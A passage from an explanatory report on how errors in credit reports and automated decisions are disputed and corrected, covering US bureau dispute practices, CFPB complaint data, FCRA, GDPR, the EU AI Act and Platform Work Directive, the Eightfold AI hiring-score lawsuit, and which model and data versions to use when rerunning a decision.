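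If an error reappears after being removed, the consumer has to dispute it again. Equifax treated the new dispute as though no earlier one had succeeded. Once someone had sent more than two disputes about the same item within 90 days, it also presumed that any further ones were frivolous unless they contained new information. Someone with a good case could therefore run out of attempts because the bureau kept repeating its mistake.

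Disputing made some people's credit files worse. In March 2022, a coding error at Equifax duplicated debt collection entries that people had disputed, affecting 46,400 files. Equifax fixed the code in April but was still removing duplicates in November.

### When a bureau calls the dispute a legal one

Whether somebody owes a debt can be a legal question as well as a factual one. If the card company argued that its settlement letter wasn't binding, the woman's dispute would depend on contract law. Since a 2010 appeals court decision, *Carvalho v. Equifax*, bureaus have argued that they need not resolve "legal" disputes. The argument has some merit, because a bureau cannot hear witnesses or interpret a contract as a court can.

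The National Consumer Law Center complains that the category of legal disputes keeps growing. In 2020, a Florida court put an allegation of forgery in that category. In *Milgram v. Chase Bank* (2023), an appeals court ruled for the furnisher because it was a legal question whether an identity thief had apparent authority to act for the victim. In *Reyes v. Equifax* (2025), another appeals court reasoned that a claim of identity theft rested on a "not-yet-adjudicated position" about whether the debt was valid.

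The letter lists cases that consumers lost, but other rulings have favored them. In *Gross v. CitiMortgage* (2022), an appeals court held that furnishers, at least, must investigate legal disputes. In *Sessa v. Trans Union* (2023), another appeals court declined to limit bureaus' duties to purely factual errors and asked whether the information was objectively and readily verifiable. That seems the better test for input errors. Who signed a loan agreement is a question of fact, even though the answer has legal consequences, and a bureau can often get good evidence on it without deciding a point of law. If bureaus' duties are limited to purely factual errors, a forgery victim may need a court judgment before the bureau will look at the error. Even a judgment may not be enough, since the National Consumer Law Center reports that debts sometimes stay on file after a court has declared that the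 person doesn't owe them.

### How many reports contain errors?

The most commonly cited figures come from a study the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) published in December 2012. The study had 1,001 participants, and trained helpers went through their reports from the three large bureaus with them. About 26% found at least one error that could affect their credit score, and the helpers encouraged them to dispute it. A bureau then changed at least one report for 21% of all participants.

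For the same study, FICO, a company that develops credit scores, rescored the original reports with the corrections made. The score changed for about 13% of participants, and about 5% moved into a better risk category. The National Consumer Law Center summarises the last figure as one in 20 people having errors so serious that they would be denied credit or have to pay more for it. That goes slightly further than the data, because no lender redid a decision. A better risk category makes better terms likely, but whether a person gets them depends on where the lender sets its cutoffs, as the mortgage example showed.

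By these numbers, about four in five people who found a potential error got at least one change. This is the closest public evidence comes to a success rate for disputes, but it probably overstates how often people acting alone get errors fixed, because the participants had expert help and a partial change counted. In the FTC's 2015 follow-up, 84 of 121 people with unresolved disputes still believed that some of the information was wrong, and half of those 84 planned to give up.

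Later evidence on error rates is weaker. Consumer Reports, a US consumer organisation, asked volunteers to check their reports in 2021, and 34% of nearly 6,000 found at least one error. In a similar exercise in 2024, 44% did. Volunteers may be more likely than others to have problems, nobody verified the errors they reported, and many of the errors concerned names and addresses. The rise therefore doesn't establish that reports have become less accurate, but the results give little reason to think the problem has gone away since 2012.

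### What happens to people who complain

Someone who can't resolve a dispute with a bureau can complain to the CFPB, which forwards the complaint and requires a reply. The CFPB's *Annual report of credit and consumer reporting complaints* (2025) analyses how the three bureaus responded to these complaints between January 2024 and June 2025.

The bureaus and the people who complain about them often disagree about whether there was an earlier dispute. About 90% of the people who complained said they had already tried to fix the problem with the bureau. Equifax confirmed an earlier dispute in about 37% of cases and TransUnion in about 30%. Experian's rate reached the consumers' rate in 2024 and then exceeded it almost every month. Consumers gave similar answers for all three bureaus, so the large differences probably come more from how the bureaus keep or check their records than from what consumers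 did. The consent order suggests one cause at Equifax, which stored information about past disputes in several systems and had to piece together the result of an earlier one.

Replies were slow and often generic. The companies have 60 days to respond. Experian has taken nearly all of that since early 2023, while TransUnion and Equifax each averaged about 40 days. By the last months of the period, all three averaged more than 50 days. The CFPB also looked for replies identical or nearly identical to those other consumers had received, and found wordings that bureaus had used more than 1,000 times. A standard reply can be correct, but it is unlikely to address the contents of a particular letter or payslip.

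ProPublica used CFPB data to measure how often complaints ended in "relief", which usually means the credit bureau reports having changed something in the file. Experian gave relief in nearly 20% of complaints in 2024 and in less than 1% in 2025. TransUnion's rate began to fall in the summer of 2025 and had roughly halved by October. Equifax showed no similar decline.

Rebecca Sheppard, an accountant in Colorado, was one of the people who complained in 2025. Her credit report listed a $240,000 student loan that belonged to her ex-husband, and her score had dropped by about 85 points. She disputed the debt twice with the bureaus, then complained to the CFPB in June. All three bureaus answered that they had verified the debt as hers, without addressing the documents she had sent. In December she tried again by certified mail and enclosed a letter from the loan's account manager stating that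 she was not responsible for it. TransUnion replied by postcard that it did not believe the request came from her. She sued all three companies in January 2026.

According to ProPublica, Sheppard had done everything the procedure requires. She had found the error, which was too large to miss, and had evidence from the lender's side that a phone call could have confirmed. TransUnion did not discuss her case but said that it cannot change information "absent sufficient documentation and clear instruction from the consumer".

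ProPublica links the fall in relief to the weakening of the CFPB, whose acting director ordered it to stop nearly all work in February 2025. The bureaus blame bogus complaints, many of them from credit repair firms, which charge people to challenge negative entries. *CFPB makes changes to complaint portal, citing abuse* (Berry, 2026) reports that complaints did grow, from 3.2 million in 2024 to 6.6 million in 2025. But if complaints had doubled and Experian had given relief to the same number of people, its relief rate would have fallen only to about 10%. The CFPB's report also shows that Experian gave relief in fewer complaints and used administrative replies more, which suggests that the company changed how it treats complaints. TransUnion acknowledged such a change, saying that it now redirects third-party complaints without enough documentation to an internal channel.

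Equifax's steadier record fits ProPublica's explanation, since Equifax was the only one of the three companies under a new order to improve its dispute process. But the order doesn't specifically mention CFPB complaints, and three companies are too few to settle the question. In another case in the data, a person in Texas complained that a fraudulent account remained on their report, and Equifax provided relief while the other two did not.

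These rates don't measure how often disputes succeed. Most people who complain to the CFPB say that a dispute has already failed, so their cases are likely to be harder than average, or less well founded. The company chooses how to categorize a complaint when closing it, and in an unknown share of complaints, consumers ask for accurate information to be removed. There is no public data on how often the bureaus' own dispute systems fix errors, as ProPublica notes. Outsiders may soon know less about complaints too, because the CFPB has decided to stop publishing what consumers write in them, according to Law360's *CFPB Will No Longer Post Narratives In Complaint Database*.

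### The Equifax order and the Experian suit

The January 2025 order requires Equifax to repair most of the weaknesses described above. Its website must show people the disputed entry as it stands, offer every dispute description that Equifax uses internally, and give examples of documents it will accept. Equifax must now evaluate a furnisher's answer before adopting it, and must write rules for spotting illogical answers. It must also measure how often each furnisher gives illogical answers, how often that furnisher verifies disputed information, and how often people have to repeat disputes about it. Furnishers that persistently do badly may have their data removed from people's files.

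The CFPB also ordered Equifax to recognise a deleted debt when a different furnisher reports it, and to check the record of earlier disputes before dismissing a new one as frivolous. For each dispute, Equifax must keep the documents, the furnisher's response and the changes to the file together for three years. The company paid $15 million and has to comply for five years, after about a year to make many of the changes. Some of these measures would help with furnishers confirming their own mistakes. A furnisher that verifies nearly everything, including claims that documents contradict, would stand out in the numbers even if each answer looked plausible on its own.

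Equifax said it had settled to move on from a long investigation, and that it had spent more than $1.5 billion on technology and infrastructure over the previous few years, according to NBC New York's *CFPB fines Equifax $15 million for errors on credit reports*.

The other two bureaus are under no comparable order. ProPublica found that the CFPB approved a similar action against TransUnion in July 2024 but never brought it, and that settlement talks ended shortly after the change of administration. In May 2025 the agency withdrew almost all of its guidance on interpreting the Fair Credit Reporting Act, as Kuehn and colleagues describe.

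The suit against Experian has survived, partly because the judge refused to pause it. The CFPB had asked for a pause in March 2025 so that its new acting director could review the case, but the judge denied the request, according to Law360's *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau v. Experian Information Solutions, Inc*. Over the following months, the two sides mostly argued about whether the agency had sued in time. They had agreed to pause the time limit for suing while they talked, but the agreement named a different Experian company from the one in the lawsuit. The judge dismissed the complaint in August with permission to amend it, and in October she rejected Experian's argument about the agreement. Experian filed its answer in November. The CFPB's page on the case, *Experian Information Solutions, Inc*, lists a January 2026 ruling on some of Experian's defences as the latest step, with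 the exchange of evidence still under way. By then no court had ruled on whether Experian's handling of disputes broke the law.

Experian calls the suit "completely without merit" and says it investigates every dispute thoroughly. In a July 2025 public comment, it argued that the vast majority of recent complaints to the CFPB were illegitimate and that it should not have to respond to each one. Regulators accept that abuse exists, but the CFPB and a House subcommittee found that the bureaus' methods of detecting third-party complaints were too broad and had led them to dismiss legitimate ones.

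People can also sue the bureaus, as Sheppard did. Consumer protection suits in US federal courts reached a ten-year high in 2025, and Law360's *FCRA, TCPA Drive Consumer Protection Suits To 10-Year High* names credit reporting disputes as one of the causes. A lawsuit can make a company review one person's documents properly, but it is a slow and expensive way to correct an error. A mortgage applicant may lose the house she wants before the case ends.

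## What must a decision-maker do once an error is corrected?

Correcting a record and redoing a decision are usually jobs for different organisations. A credit bureau may delete a false debt a month after a lender has refused a mortgage because of it, and the refusal stands unless somebody reopens it. The law can impose four duties: to show the person the facts, to correct the wrong ones, to tell whoever relied on them, and to decide again. US and European law both cover the first two in some detail. They differ sharply on whether a bureau must tell past recipients without being asked, and neither does much to require a new decision.

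The table compares the main US law on credit reports with four other sets of rules. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, is the EU's main law on personal data.

| Rules | Show the facts | Correct them | Tell those who relied on them | Decide again |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Fair Credit Reporting Act | The lender discloses the score and names the bureau, which supplies the report | The bureau, in 30 to 45 days | The bureau, for deleted items, if the person asks and names the recipients | No duty |
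| EU GDPR | A copy of the data, normally within a month, and an account of how an automated decision used them | Whoever holds the data, without undue delay | Every recipient, unless this is impossible or takes disproportionate effort | A human must review a fully automated decision on request, but need not rerun it |
| EU Platform Work Directive | Written reasons for suspensions and similar decisions | As in the GDPR | As in the GDPR | The platform must answer within two weeks, and put right a decision that infringes the worker's rights or pay compensation |
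| UK data protection law | Much as in the GDPR | As in the GDPR | As in the GDPR | A human must review a fully automated decision on request |
| California privacy rules | The data and, from January 2027, how the system reached its result | The business, though most credit reporting data are exempt | Contractors and service providers that hold the data | From January 2027, an opt-out or an appeal to a human, with exceptions |

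### What a US lender owes a refused applicant

A US lender that refuses an applicant even partly because of a credit report must send her an adverse action notice. Section 615 of the Fair Credit Reporting Act, in the U.S. Code, requires the lender to disclose the credit score it used. The lender must also name the bureau that supplied the report (OpenJurist, *15 USC 1681m*), and she can get a free copy if she asks within 60 days. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act also entitles her to the main reasons for the refusal. If her loan file lists the wrong income, a reason such as "income insufficient" may be her only clue, because credit reports don't include income.

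Suppose the bureau accepts the letter from the refused applicant in the previous section, whose report still showed $2,000 overdue on a card debt she had settled. The bureau must send her a revised report, but it has to tell the lender only if she asks. Under section 611 of the Fair Credit Reporting Act, she can name anyone who received the wrong report in the past six months, or in the past two years if it was for a job, and the bureau must then notify them.

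This right covers items that the bureau has deleted and statements of dispute that the person has added, but the section doesn't mention items that the bureau has changed. If the bureau keeps the card account and reduces the balance to zero, which is better for the woman than deletion, the wording doesn't clearly oblige it to notify anyone. The six-month limit narrows the right further. Rebecca Sheppard, whose report listed her ex-husband's student loan, complained to the CFPB in June 2025 and was still in dispute with the bureaus the following January. By then, a lender that had refused her in the spring would have fallen outside the limit.

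A lender that does receive a notice has no duty under either section to act on it. Some lenders will reconsider if the applicant calls; otherwise she has to apply again. The lender will judge a new application on her circumstances, its rules and its interest rates at the later date, so applying again isn't the same as getting a new decision on the old application.

Credit cards are a partial exception. Under the CARD Act of 2009, an issuer that raises a customer's interest rate because of her credit risk must review the increase at least every six months and lower the rate if the review supports it. The issuer would consider a corrected credit report at the next review. However, the rule applies only to increases on existing accounts and doesn't require the issuer to refund the extra interest she has already paid.

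Public agencies have a stronger duty to listen than private lenders, which have no constitutional obligation to hear challenges to their decisions. *Challenging the Machine* (Landau, Dempsey and colleagues, 2024), a set of recommendations that followed a workshop of officials, engineers and lawyers, notes that the US Constitution often requires government bodies to let people challenge decisions about them, as part of due process. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), for example, the Supreme Court required a hearing before a state could cut off someone's welfare payments. That hearing gives the claimant a chance to correct a wrong fact while the decision is still open.

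### Rapid rescoring

Mortgage lenders can quickly get a decision recomputed through a process called rapid rescoring. It begins when a borrower gives her loan officer proof of an error, such as a settlement letter from a card company. The loan officer sends the proof to the reseller, a company that combines the three large bureaus' reports into one for mortgage lenders. The reseller passes it to the bureau staff who handle these requests, and they update the file once they are satisfied with the evidence. The reseller then orders a new score, and the lender runs the application again.

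A rescore usually takes a few business days, compared with 30 to 45 days for an ordinary dispute. If a house sale closes in three weeks, an ordinary dispute may well finish too late for the borrower to buy the house, but a rescore leaves time to rerun the application and prepare the papers.

Only the lender can order a rapid rescore, and no law obliges it to request one for the borrower. If she takes the dispute to the reseller herself, the slower legal procedure in section 611 applies. The reseller has five business days to determine whether it caused the error. It must correct its own mistakes within 20 days of receiving her notice and send any other dispute to the bureau, which then investigates in the usual way.

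Borrowers can also use rapid rescoring for recourse. A borrower who does owe $2,000 can pay it off and ask her loan officer to have the lower balance added to her file before the next monthly update. The procedure is much the same as for correcting an error. In both cases, lenders have a commercial reason to help, since a higher score may let them make a loan they would otherwise lose.

That incentive also explains the service's limits. It depends on a pending application and a loan large enough to be worth a loan officer's time, so it does little for someone refused a credit card or a flat. It also covers only facts in the credit file, so the applicant whose income the lender recorded as $4,000 instead of $6,000 needs the lender to correct its own form. Still, rapid rescoring shows that lenders can correct a fact and redo a decision within a week when they have an incentive to.

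### Notice before a hiring decision

Employers that use background checks must give notice earlier than lenders do. Before an employer rejects someone because of a consumer report (a legal category that includes credit reports and background checks), it must send a pre-adverse action notice with a copy of the report and a summary of the person's rights. It may reject the applicant and send the final notice after a reasonable wait, according to Fisher Phillips' *Job Applicants Sue AI Screening Company for FCRA Violations* (2026).

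Notice at this stage is far more useful than a letter after the refusal. The applicant sees the record itself rather than a summary of reasons. If it lists somebody else's conviction, she can explain before the employer decides, so no decision has to be reopened.

The weakness is that the statute doesn't set the length of the wait, and many employers allow only about five business days. The company that compiled the report has 30 days to investigate a dispute, so an applicant can act promptly and still lose the job before the correction arrives. The employer may hold the job open, but the statute doesn't require it to. The applicant's best chance is often to send her evidence straight to the employer.

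### Are Eightfold AI's scores consumer reports?

These protections apply only if the employer uses a consumer report, and it is unclear whether an AI-generated score counts as one. Eightfold AI sells software that ranks job applicants. In the *Kistler et al. v. Eightfold AI Inc. complaint* (2026), two applicants allege that the company combines their applications with outside information, such as social media profiles and location data, and uses a language model to score them from 0 to 5 on their "likelihood of success". They also allege that recruiters often discard low-ranked applications without reading them, and that applicants can't see or correct the outside information. Fortune (2026) reports that Eightfold disputes the claims.

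Under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, a consumer report can be any communication about a person's character, reputation or personal characteristics that a "consumer reporting agency" supplies for use in deciding, among other things, whether to employ that person. According to Fox Rothschild's *When AI Meets the FCRA* (2026), the argument that a tool's output is a consumer report gets stronger as the tool moves from organising facts, such as job titles and dates, to drawing conclusions about the candidate. By that standard, a "hireability" score looks more like a consumer report than a sorted list of CVs does.

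It is harder to establish that Eightfold is a consumer reporting agency, a company that regularly assembles or evaluates information about people to supply reports to others. Eightfold argues that it makes software that employers build into their own systems for internal use, according to MLex's *Eightfold AI moves to dismiss US privacy case* (2026). In a later brief, summarised in MLex's *Eightfold AI files reply in support of dismissing US privacy case* (2026), it denied compiling dossiers from third-party sources or selling reports. In *AI Hiring Tools and Consumer Reports* (2026), Epstein Becker Green also expects the court to consider whether the company assembles information for the purpose the statute describes, and whether an exemption applies to information that comes solely from a company's own dealings with the person.

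The disagreement about outside data seems the most important one for input errors. If the software reads only what the applicant sent the employer, she already knows what facts it had, and it resembles a spreadsheet the employer fills in. If it adds facts from elsewhere, her score may depend on the profile of someone else with the same name, and she has no way to find out.

To support the applicants' position, the complaint cites 2024 CFPB guidance under which a vendor could be a consumer reporting agency if it used data from sources other than the employer receiving the score. But the law firm Goodwin reports that the agency withdrew almost all its guidance on the Act in 2025 and also dropped a proposal to apply the Act to data brokers that sell sensitive information. The applicants must therefore rely mainly on the text of the statute.

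The Act's dispute process suits scores badly. A bureau can ask an employer whether someone worked there in 2019, but it can't verify in the same way that she is an "introvert", one of the labels Eightfold gives applicants, according to Akin Gump's *AI Hiring Platform Faces FCRA Class Action Over Data Use* (2026). This is a better reason for doubt than the one in TechTarget's *The legal mistake courts should avoid in Eightfold AI lawsuit* (2026), which argues that legislators rather than courts should settle the matter because the laws are decades old. Age alone is a weak objection, since the laws' definitions are general and don't depend on how a company produces its report.

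The case began in a California state court in January 2026 and has since moved to the federal court for the Northern District of California. In April, Eightfold asked the judge to dismiss it, and in July it filed its final brief on that request. Mills (2026), in *AI Hiring Lawsuits Shaping Employment Law*, still described the question as open on 1 October.

If the applicants win, people like them could get a notice, a copy of the report and a way to dispute it, but an employer would not have to rank them again after a correction. They would mainly gain time, because the pre-adverse notice would reach them before the rejection. They might not gain even that if the employer never opens low-ranked applications, because it might deny having made a decision about them.

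### Access and correction under the GDPR

The GDPR applies to almost any organisation that holds personal data, so an applicant in the EU has the same basic rights against the bureau, the lender and the employer. She can use them without waiting for a refusal.

Article 15 entitles her to a copy of her data and to know who has received it. In a 2023 case about the Austrian postal service, the EU's Court of Justice held that people can normally insist on the recipients' actual names. Article 16 entitles her to have inaccurate data corrected without undue delay and incomplete data completed. While the organisation checks a disputed fact, Article 18 lets her stop it from using that fact for most purposes. US law has no general equivalent, so a lender there may keep relying on a disputed debt during the investigation.

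Unlike the US rule, Article 19 of the GDPR requires an organisation that corrects or erases data to tell every past recipient without waiting for a request, unless this is impossible or takes disproportionate effort. The duty has no six-month limit and covers changed items as well as deleted ones. The woman with the settled card wouldn't need to remember which lenders had seen her report, because the bureau would be responsible for contacting them. A lender that learned of the correction would then have to correct its own copy, because the GDPR requires every organisation to keep the data it uses accurate.

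None of this changes a decision the lender has already made. To challenge it, she needs article 22, which restricts solely automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects. An organisation may make such decisions if they are necessary for a contract, if the person explicitly consents, or if another law authorises them. For decisions based on contract or consent, article 22(3) gives her the right to have a human intervene, to express her point of view and to contest the decision.

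The article doesn't define what contesting involves or what must happen if she is right. European data protection authorities expect the reviewer to have the power to change the decision and to consider all the relevant data, including anything she adds. A reviewer who kept using the wrong income would hardly meet that standard. But the reviewer may weigh the corrected income using their own judgement without rerunning the model, so she may not learn whether the error changed the automated result.

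The right to express a point of view can also cover facts that were never in the record. Freiesleben and colleagues call this "neglected overruling evidence" and treat it as a separate ground for reversing a decision. For example, a low-income applicant might have a relative who guarantees the loan. Her file would contain no error, but the decision might still change once a human considered the guarantee.

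### SCHUFA and Dun & Bradstreet Austria

Article 22 has a gap when a bureau calculates a score automatically and a lender then makes the decision, because the bureau can say it decided nothing and the lender can say a person was involved. The Court of Justice dealt with this in *SCHUFA* (C-634/21) in December 2023. A lender in Germany had refused a woman a loan after receiving her score from SCHUFA, the country's leading credit bureau. She asked SCHUFA to give her information about her data and to delete entries she considered wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and explained in general terms how it calculated scores, but refused to reveal how it weighted the inputs.

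The Court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. For such scores, the Court rejected SCHUFA's defence, which was much like Equifax's point that bureaus don't make lending decisions. A person can therefore contest such a score with the bureau, but if she succeeds, she still has to persuade the lender to use the new score.

*Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), from February 2025, concerned what a person can learn about an automated decision. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet rated her a poor credit risk. Article 15 gave her a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved", but Dun & Bradstreet wouldn't explain the result. The Court held that she was entitled to an intelligible account of the procedure and principles actually applied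 to her data, and that a complex formula would not be enough.

The Court also suggested that the Austrian court could find it sufficient for the company to tell her the extent to which a change in the data would have led to a different outcome. The Court offered this only as one way of meeting the duty, though it is sometimes read as a right to counterfactual explanations or even to what-if queries. The company can apparently choose which change to describe, so it could describe a change to an accurate field and leave the false one unmentioned, as Huang and Grote's argument about counterfactuals showed. The copy of the data under article 15 is a better safeguard for someone looking for an input error.

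A company can still claim that information is a trade secret, but it can't simply refuse to disclose it, as Northpointe did with the weights in its prison risk scores. The Court requires such a company to give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much the person may see.

### The AI Act and the Platform Work Directive

A lender can avoid article 22 of the GDPR by having an employee make the final decision without relying too heavily on the score. Article 86 of the EU's AI Act covers some of these cases. It applies to decisions that seriously affect a person and are based on the output of certain high-risk systems, including many used in lending, hiring and public benefits. The person can ask for a clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Article 86 doesn't give them a right to correct a fact or get a new decision,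 so they would still need other laws for that.

The AI Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the date this right would take effect. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing the rules on high-risk systems, and in May 2026 negotiators agreed on 2 December 2027 for systems of this kind. Article 86 is in a different chapter from the postponed rules, but it relies on them to define which systems are high-risk, so people may not be able to make much use of it before December 2027.

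The Platform Work Directive comes closest to requiring a new decision. It protects people who work through digital platforms, such as drivers and couriers. EU countries had until 2 December 2026 to write it into national law. Only a human may decide to suspend or close a worker's account. The platform must give written reasons for such a decision by the day it takes effect, and must also explain other decisions that an automated system made or supported.

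The worker can then ask for a review, and the platform must send a reasoned written reply within two weeks. If the decision infringed her rights, the platform must correct it promptly or, if that is no longer possible, compensate her for the damage. For example, a platform might suspend a courier's account because its software recorded another courier's late deliveries as hers. If the suspension had already ended, paying her for lost work might be the only remedy.

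Even here, the decision-maker has to change the decision only if it infringed the worker's rights, and a wrong fact may not always do that. But workers get more protection than most borrowers do anywhere: a deadline, a written answer, and payment when a decision can't be redone.

### Colorado, California and the United Kingdom

Colorado's 2024 AI Act would have given Americans their broadest right to challenge an automated decision. A person harmed by a high-risk system's decision about a loan, a job, housing or another important matter could have corrected wrong personal data and appealed, with human review where technically feasible. The law never took effect in that form. Epstein Becker Green's *Workplace AI Regulation in 2026* (2026) reports that the AI company xAI challenged it in court, the US Department of Justice joined the case, and a judge paused enforcement in April 2026. On 14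 May the governor signed a replacement, SB 26-189, which applies from 1 January 2027. The new law appears to keep the right to correct factual errors, but it appears to limit the right to ask for human review and reconsideration to what is commercially reasonable. The strength of that second right will depend largely on the state's final rules and on how readily the state accepts a company's claim that review would cost too much.

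California's privacy law already gives residents a general right to correct inaccurate personal information. From January 2027, separate rules will apply to businesses using automated systems that replace or largely replace human judgement in areas such as lending, housing and employment. People will be able to learn how the system reached its result and to opt out of automated decisions. A business does not have to offer the opt-out if people can appeal to a human reviewer who considers the information they submit and has the authority to overturn the decision.

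That appeal would work well for input errors, but the business decides whether to offer it. For some hiring decisions, an employer doesn't have to offer the opt-out or the appeal if its tool works as intended and doesn't unlawfully discriminate. A tool can meet those conditions overall and still use a wrong fact about one applicant. The privacy law also exempts most data covered by the Fair Credit Reporting Act, so it provides little additional help with errors in credit reports.

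California's legislature has also passed SB 947, which covers firing and discipline. According to Mills, the bill would bar employers from relying solely on an automated system for these decisions and require independent verification. Workers would receive notice of the data used and how to reach a human reviewer. The governor had until 30 September 2026 to act, but on 1 October Mills still listed the bill as awaiting his signature.

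The UK loosened its rules on fully automated decisions in February 2026, when provisions of the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 took effect. Organisations may now make these decisions on any lawful basis except, in most cases, where they use sensitive data such as health records. But they must tell people about significant decisions of this kind and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. British applicants also keep their separate rights to access and correct their data but, like applicants in the EU, have no explicit right to have the same system run again.

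### An individual right or system-wide rules?

The case for an individual right to contest rests partly on the rule of law. Anyone with power over another person's home, income or liberty should have to hear that person's side. If anything, a computer's involvement strengthens this obligation, because people tend to trust a machine's output too much and to discount challenges to it. Even someone who loses benefits from a hearing, since she at least learns why she lost and has had a chance to answer.

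A right to contest also makes decisions more accurate, and this argument is strongest for input errors. A loan applicant knows what she earns and which debts she has paid. An audit of the lender's model as a whole could easily miss a wrong income in one file, and checking every file independently would cost far more than asking the applicants.

Credit card disputes suggest that private companies could handle challenges at the speed and scale of automated decisions, despite sceptics' doubts. Under the US Fair Credit Billing Act, a customer can dispute a wrong charge in writing, and the card company must resolve the dispute within two billing cycles, or 90 days at most. It can't try to collect the disputed amount in the meantime, which gives it a reason to resolve the dispute quickly. A lender that has refused a loan loses nothing by waiting. Loans are also harder to put right, because correcting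 a charge corrects the bill, but a lender that corrects an error must still make a new decision, and it may no longer have the money or the rate on offer.

One argument for system-wide regulation is that some people never complain and others give up, as many in the FTC's follow-up study planned to. Landau and colleagues note that people on low incomes find it especially hard to challenge cuts to their benefits, because they often can't afford a lawyer and free legal services have very limited capacity. If only confident people with time to spare can use a right to challenge decisions, it may help those who need it least. Audits, impact assessments and rules on data quality can protect everyone, including people who don't know that they were judged by an automated system.

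Some errors are also invisible to individuals, as Equifax's scoring fault was. Goodwin reports that New York State later obtained $725,000 for redress and penalties over that fault, which had affected more than 75,000 New Yorkers, and that Equifax agreed to review how it makes technical changes. The review may prevent another such error, but it didn't give anyone a new decision on a loan.

System-wide rules work only if they are enforced. New York City has required annual bias audits of automated hiring tools since 2023, but in December 2025 the state comptroller found the city's enforcement "ineffective," according to Mills. The city has since begun its own investigations and issued its first real fines. Weak enforcement also weakens individual rights, but a person who has the right to sue doesn't have to wait for a regulator to act.

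The two approaches work better together. Landau and colleagues recommend that agencies monitor how many challenges they receive and what the challenges are about, because a high rate may reveal a flaw that requires redesigning or abandoning the system. This monitoring only works if people can bring challenges. Landau and colleagues wanted the US government to make such standards binding under a 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025.

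For input errors, a simple rule could combine both approaches. A lender that receives notice of a correction within a set period would have to rerun the application and tell the applicant whether the result had changed. The applicant wouldn't need to know that she had a right, and the lender wouldn't have to review most cases by hand. Most corrections in the FTC's main study left people in the same risk category, so many reruns would probably leave the decision unchanged. Most of the expense would come from deciding what to offer people whose result did change, particularly if a flat has gone to another tenant or interest rates have risen since the refusal.

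## What should stay the same when a decision is recomputed?

The model, the applicant's other data and the approval threshold may all have changed since the refusal, so a lender that agrees to rerun an application with the correct income has to choose which version of each to use. Different choices can lead to different decisions, and a lender with no fixed policy could pick whichever combination suits it.

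### One applicant, eight reruns

The applicant from the first section has a true income of $6,000, but the lender has $4,000 on file. Suppose the lender refused her in March, when its model estimated her repayment probability at 0.78 and the threshold was 0.85. The lender accepts her correction in September. By then it has retrained the model and raised the threshold to 0.88, and she has taken out a car loan. The estimates below all use her true income.

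| Model | Her other data | Estimate | March threshold (0.85) | September threshold (0.88) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March | March | 0.91 | Approve | Approve |
| September | March | 0.87 | Approve | Refuse |
| March | September | 0.86 | Approve | Refuse |
| September | September | 0.83 | Refuse | Refuse |

Four of the eight combinations approve her. Keeping everything from March is fairest to her, because it puts her where she would have been without the error. It also treats her like everyone else who applied that month, and it is the only rerun that isolates the effect of the wrong income. But the lender would be making the loan in September, based on an estimate that ignores the car loan.

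Using everything from September is fair to the lender, which carries the risk from then on, and to people applying that month under the same rules. But this amounts to a new application, and because the correction took six months, she would lose a loan she should have had.

The mixed cases can also be useful. If the lender has found that its March model was inaccurate or discriminatory, running the September model on her March data comes closer to the decision she deserved at the time, although nobody else who applied in March faced that model. Running the March model on her September data holds the lender to its old rules while letting it consider changes in her finances. But the refusal may have caused those changes. If she bought the car because she couldn't move closer to work, the lender would be counting the results of its own mistake against her.

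Applying the old threshold is fair to her if the lender raised it for reasons unrelated to her, such as higher funding costs. Doing so would still look odd to a September applicant whom the lender refused at 0.87.

A lender could reasonably do two reruns. The March rerun shows whether the error caused the refusal. If it did, the September rerun helps the lender decide what to offer the applicant now. In this example, she should have had the loan but may no longer be able to afford it, so compensation might serve her better than the loan.

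### How long the old model lasts

Fannie Mae has sometimes kept the old rules for cases resubmitted to Desktop Underwriter and sometimes applied new ones. When a new version arrived in March 2021, cases that lenders had created under version 10.3 stayed on that version even if they were resubmitted later, according to NewRez's *Bulletin 2021-030 Fannie Mae DU Version 11.0 Desktop Underwriter/Desktop Originator* (2021). But most of the changes in Fannie Mae's *Desktop Underwriter/Desktop Originator Release Notes DU Version 12.1 September Update* (2026) apply to any case submitted or resubmitted after the evening of 25 September. A lender that corrects a case and resubmits it after that evening therefore gets the new rules.

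Such dates can also change how the system evaluates the same record. From July 2019, it disregarded missed payments on accounts that the credit report marked as affected by a natural disaster. Fannie Mae's *Desktop Underwriter/Desktop Originator Release Notes DU Version 10.3 August Update* (2020) announced the end of this practice for cases created on or after 16 August 2020.

Old versions eventually become unavailable. Fannie Mae retired version 10.3 in February 2023. Lenders could still read their old results, but they had to create a new case to get an updated recommendation. The cases were at least 23 months old by then, which is long enough to finish most mortgage applications but not every lawsuit.

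Other lenders change their models much faster. *Risk, Data, Alignment* (2026), a study of credit scoring in Kenya, describes a large bank that updates its behavioural models every month. A US credit report dispute can take 45 days, so such a model could change before the dispute ended. These updates matter for individuals, too. In *PDx* (2025), a study of a digital lending model, each new version weighted the variables differently.

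An update can reverse many individual decisions while barely changing overall accuracy. *Predictive Churn with the Set of Good Models* (Watson-Daniels, du Pin Calmon and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a 90% accurate model replaced by a 91% accurate one. If the new model fixes some of the old one's mistakes and makes no new ones, the two differ on 1% of people. If they make entirely separate mistakes, they differ on 19%. In experiments with a standard neural network, doubling the training data changed 5.0% of predictions on a credit dataset and 4.2% on a mortgage dataset. Adding about 5% more data changed 2.9% and 0.7%, respectively.

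A lender that no longer has its old model should therefore run the current one twice, once with the wrong fact and once with the corrected one. If the current model approves the applicant only with the corrected fact, the correction changed the outcome. If it approves her both times, the model update did.

### When one person's result depends on others

A lender can usually rerun one loan application without affecting anyone else's. But when scores compare people with each other, recomputing one can change the others, as *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017) shows.

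From 2011 to 2015, the Houston school district rated its teachers partly with EVAAS, a program owned by the software company SAS. EVAAS compared the growth in a teacher's students' test scores with the statewide average. Teachers with low EVAAS scores could lose their jobs, and in 2012 the district set a goal of keeping no more than 15% of the teachers it rated ineffective. The teachers' union and nine teachers sued.

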